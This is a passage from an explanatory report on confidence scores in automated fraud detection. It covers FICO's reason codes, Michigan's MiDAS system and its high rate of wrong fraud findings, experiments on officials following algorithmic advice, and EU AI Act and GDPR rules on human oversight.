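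During training, Reason Reporter divides the values of each input into ranges and summarises the scores that past transactions in each range received. For each new transaction, it finds the inputs whose past scores are closest to the new score. Suppose a payment scores 900. If past payments of a similar size averaged 880, and those at a similar time of day averaged 300, the size of the payment is the more likely reason for the score.

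These reasons come from past scores and may not match how past cases turned out. An analyst who reads that the amount is unusually high still doesn't know how many payments of that size were fraudulent. FICO's account doesn't mention a confidence percentage or give data on whether the reasons helped analysts choose which cases to examine.

### Fraud findings without human review in Michigan

In late 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could accuse people of fraud and collect money from them without any employee looking at the case. It used logic trees, fixed sequences of rules that the agency had written. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), described the automated process:

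1. MiDAS flagged a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and a claimant's eligibility for benefits.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS found that they had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant denied any intent.
4. It demanded repayment and a penalty. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and still did not pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

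One claimant, who says she never saw the questionnaire, owed $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Many people learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline.

MiDAS had no way to determine whether a claimant had meant to deceive the agency. A confidence percentage such as "95% likely that the records do not match" could have been accurate while the fraud finding was wrong. Some of the discrepancies were not real either. The agency later found that employers had reported wages by quarter, and that claimants had not always earned those wages in the weeks when they claimed benefits.

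Many accounts give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. Michigan Public, in *State review* (2016), traces this figure to a review of some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged as fraud. The agency then reviewed all the findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed, as Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports:

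| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the agency later judged about 70% of the findings to be wrong. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. If the review was right, findings made by the computer alone should have had an average confidence of about 15%.

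Cases that went to an investigator had about half the reversal rate, but the investigators may not have caused the difference, since the agency may have sent them stronger cases. The 44% reversal rate for these cases is still very high for findings that a person had supposedly checked. According to the court, staff could make findings with the same logic trees as the software, and someone who applies the same rules to the same discrepancy is unlikely to find the mistake.

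CSG, a consulting company that advised the agency, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. Under CSG's plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system but not to agree with it, which would have made it easier to accept a fraud finding than to question it. If the system had shown a low confidence score, examiners would have had to take on extra work to act on it. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

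The agency's records do not always show whether a person was involved. The word "batch" beside a step meant that MiDAS had completed it automatically. In one claimant's file, "batch" appeared beside steps completed seconds apart, yet the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the findings.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes an agreement in which the agency committed to keeping the practices it had adopted since then, including having trained staff review every potential fraud case. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million after its review.

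Claimants also sued for damages. Michigan's Supreme Court limited their class action to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). About 3,000 people shared a $20 million settlement, approved in January 2024 (University of Michigan, 2024). In a separate case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law.

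### Why the records cannot isolate the effect of a percentage

Records like these are good evidence of harm and of written procedures. They show what happened to Dutch parents and Michigan's unemployed, which experiments with a few cents at stake could not have revealed. Inquiries can also compel officials to explain themselves. A parliamentary committee heard witnesses under oath for the Dutch House of Representatives' report *Unprecedented injustice*.

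But the systems differ in far more than their displays, including the penalties for a mistake, the rules staff apply, and what happens after a wrong decision. Dutch reviewers could not see what a score was based on, and DWP's staff cannot see the score at all, yet the recorded consequences are very different. Scandals also attract inquiries, so the public record probably contains more about systems that failed badly than about ordinary ones.

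DWP is unusually well placed to test how showing staff a percentage affects their decisions, because it already calculates a fraud probability and mixes in random cases. It could show the probability for randomly chosen referrals, compare those decisions with decisions on the other referrals, and have the outcomes checked independently.

### Do officials follow algorithmic advice?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, report three survey experiments in the Netherlands on how people respond to algorithmic advice when making decisions about teachers' jobs, not fraud. They tested for automation bias by comparing how far people followed an algorithm's prediction and an equivalent prediction from a human expert when other evidence contained warning signs. They also tested for selective adherence, where people follow advice more readily if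 it matches a stereotype about a group.

| Study | Participants | More adherence to the algorithm than to the expert? | More adherence when advice matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No evidence | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No evidence | Yes, for both kinds of adviser |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

The first result doesn't rule out overreliance on the algorithm, because somebody who accepted every prediction, whether from an algorithm or an expert, would also show no difference between the two.

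The second study suggests that reviewers may accept a doubtful flag more readily when the claimant belongs to a group they already suspect. If so, they may ignore a low confidence score in those cases, when it should make them look again. The third study did not find this pattern among civil servants. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment had no similar group of officials from before the scandal, so it cannot show that the scandal was the cause. None of the three studies tested whether stating the algorithm's confidence changed people's decisions.

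### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require organisations to give staff certain information about "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that cover a system's accuracy and limitations and help deployers (the organisations using the system) interpret its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

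None of these articles specifically requires a confidence percentage for each case, or the number of past cases that percentage is based on. A provider might meet much of Article 13 with a manual that gives average accuracy, which can look excellent even when the confidence percentages on flagged cases are far too high.

The Act treats benefits and payments differently. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The list also includes systems that assess creditworthiness, with an exception for those that detect financial fraud. A card-fraud model like Falcon would therefore normally be exempt from these duties, while a model that helps decide benefit claims would normally be subject to them. A model that only selects claims for review is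 harder to classify, because Article 6 exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but not if they profile people.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

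Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay. The court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

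Article 22 may therefore still apply even when an employee formally makes the last decision. If reviewers accept nearly every flag marked "97% likely to be fraud", the score may determine the outcome in practice. The argument that people make the decisions would be stronger if the percentage led reviewers to examine doubtful cases properly, and weaker if it encouraged them to approve flags faster.

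The SCHUFA ruling concerned contracts with lenders, so it does not directly settle whether selecting somebody for a fraud check is also a decision under Article 22. The Dutch government asked its data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about this in April 2024. The regulator responded with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which covers tools that select tax returns and benefit applications. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (August 2025), the regulator urged the tax authority to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against Article 22.
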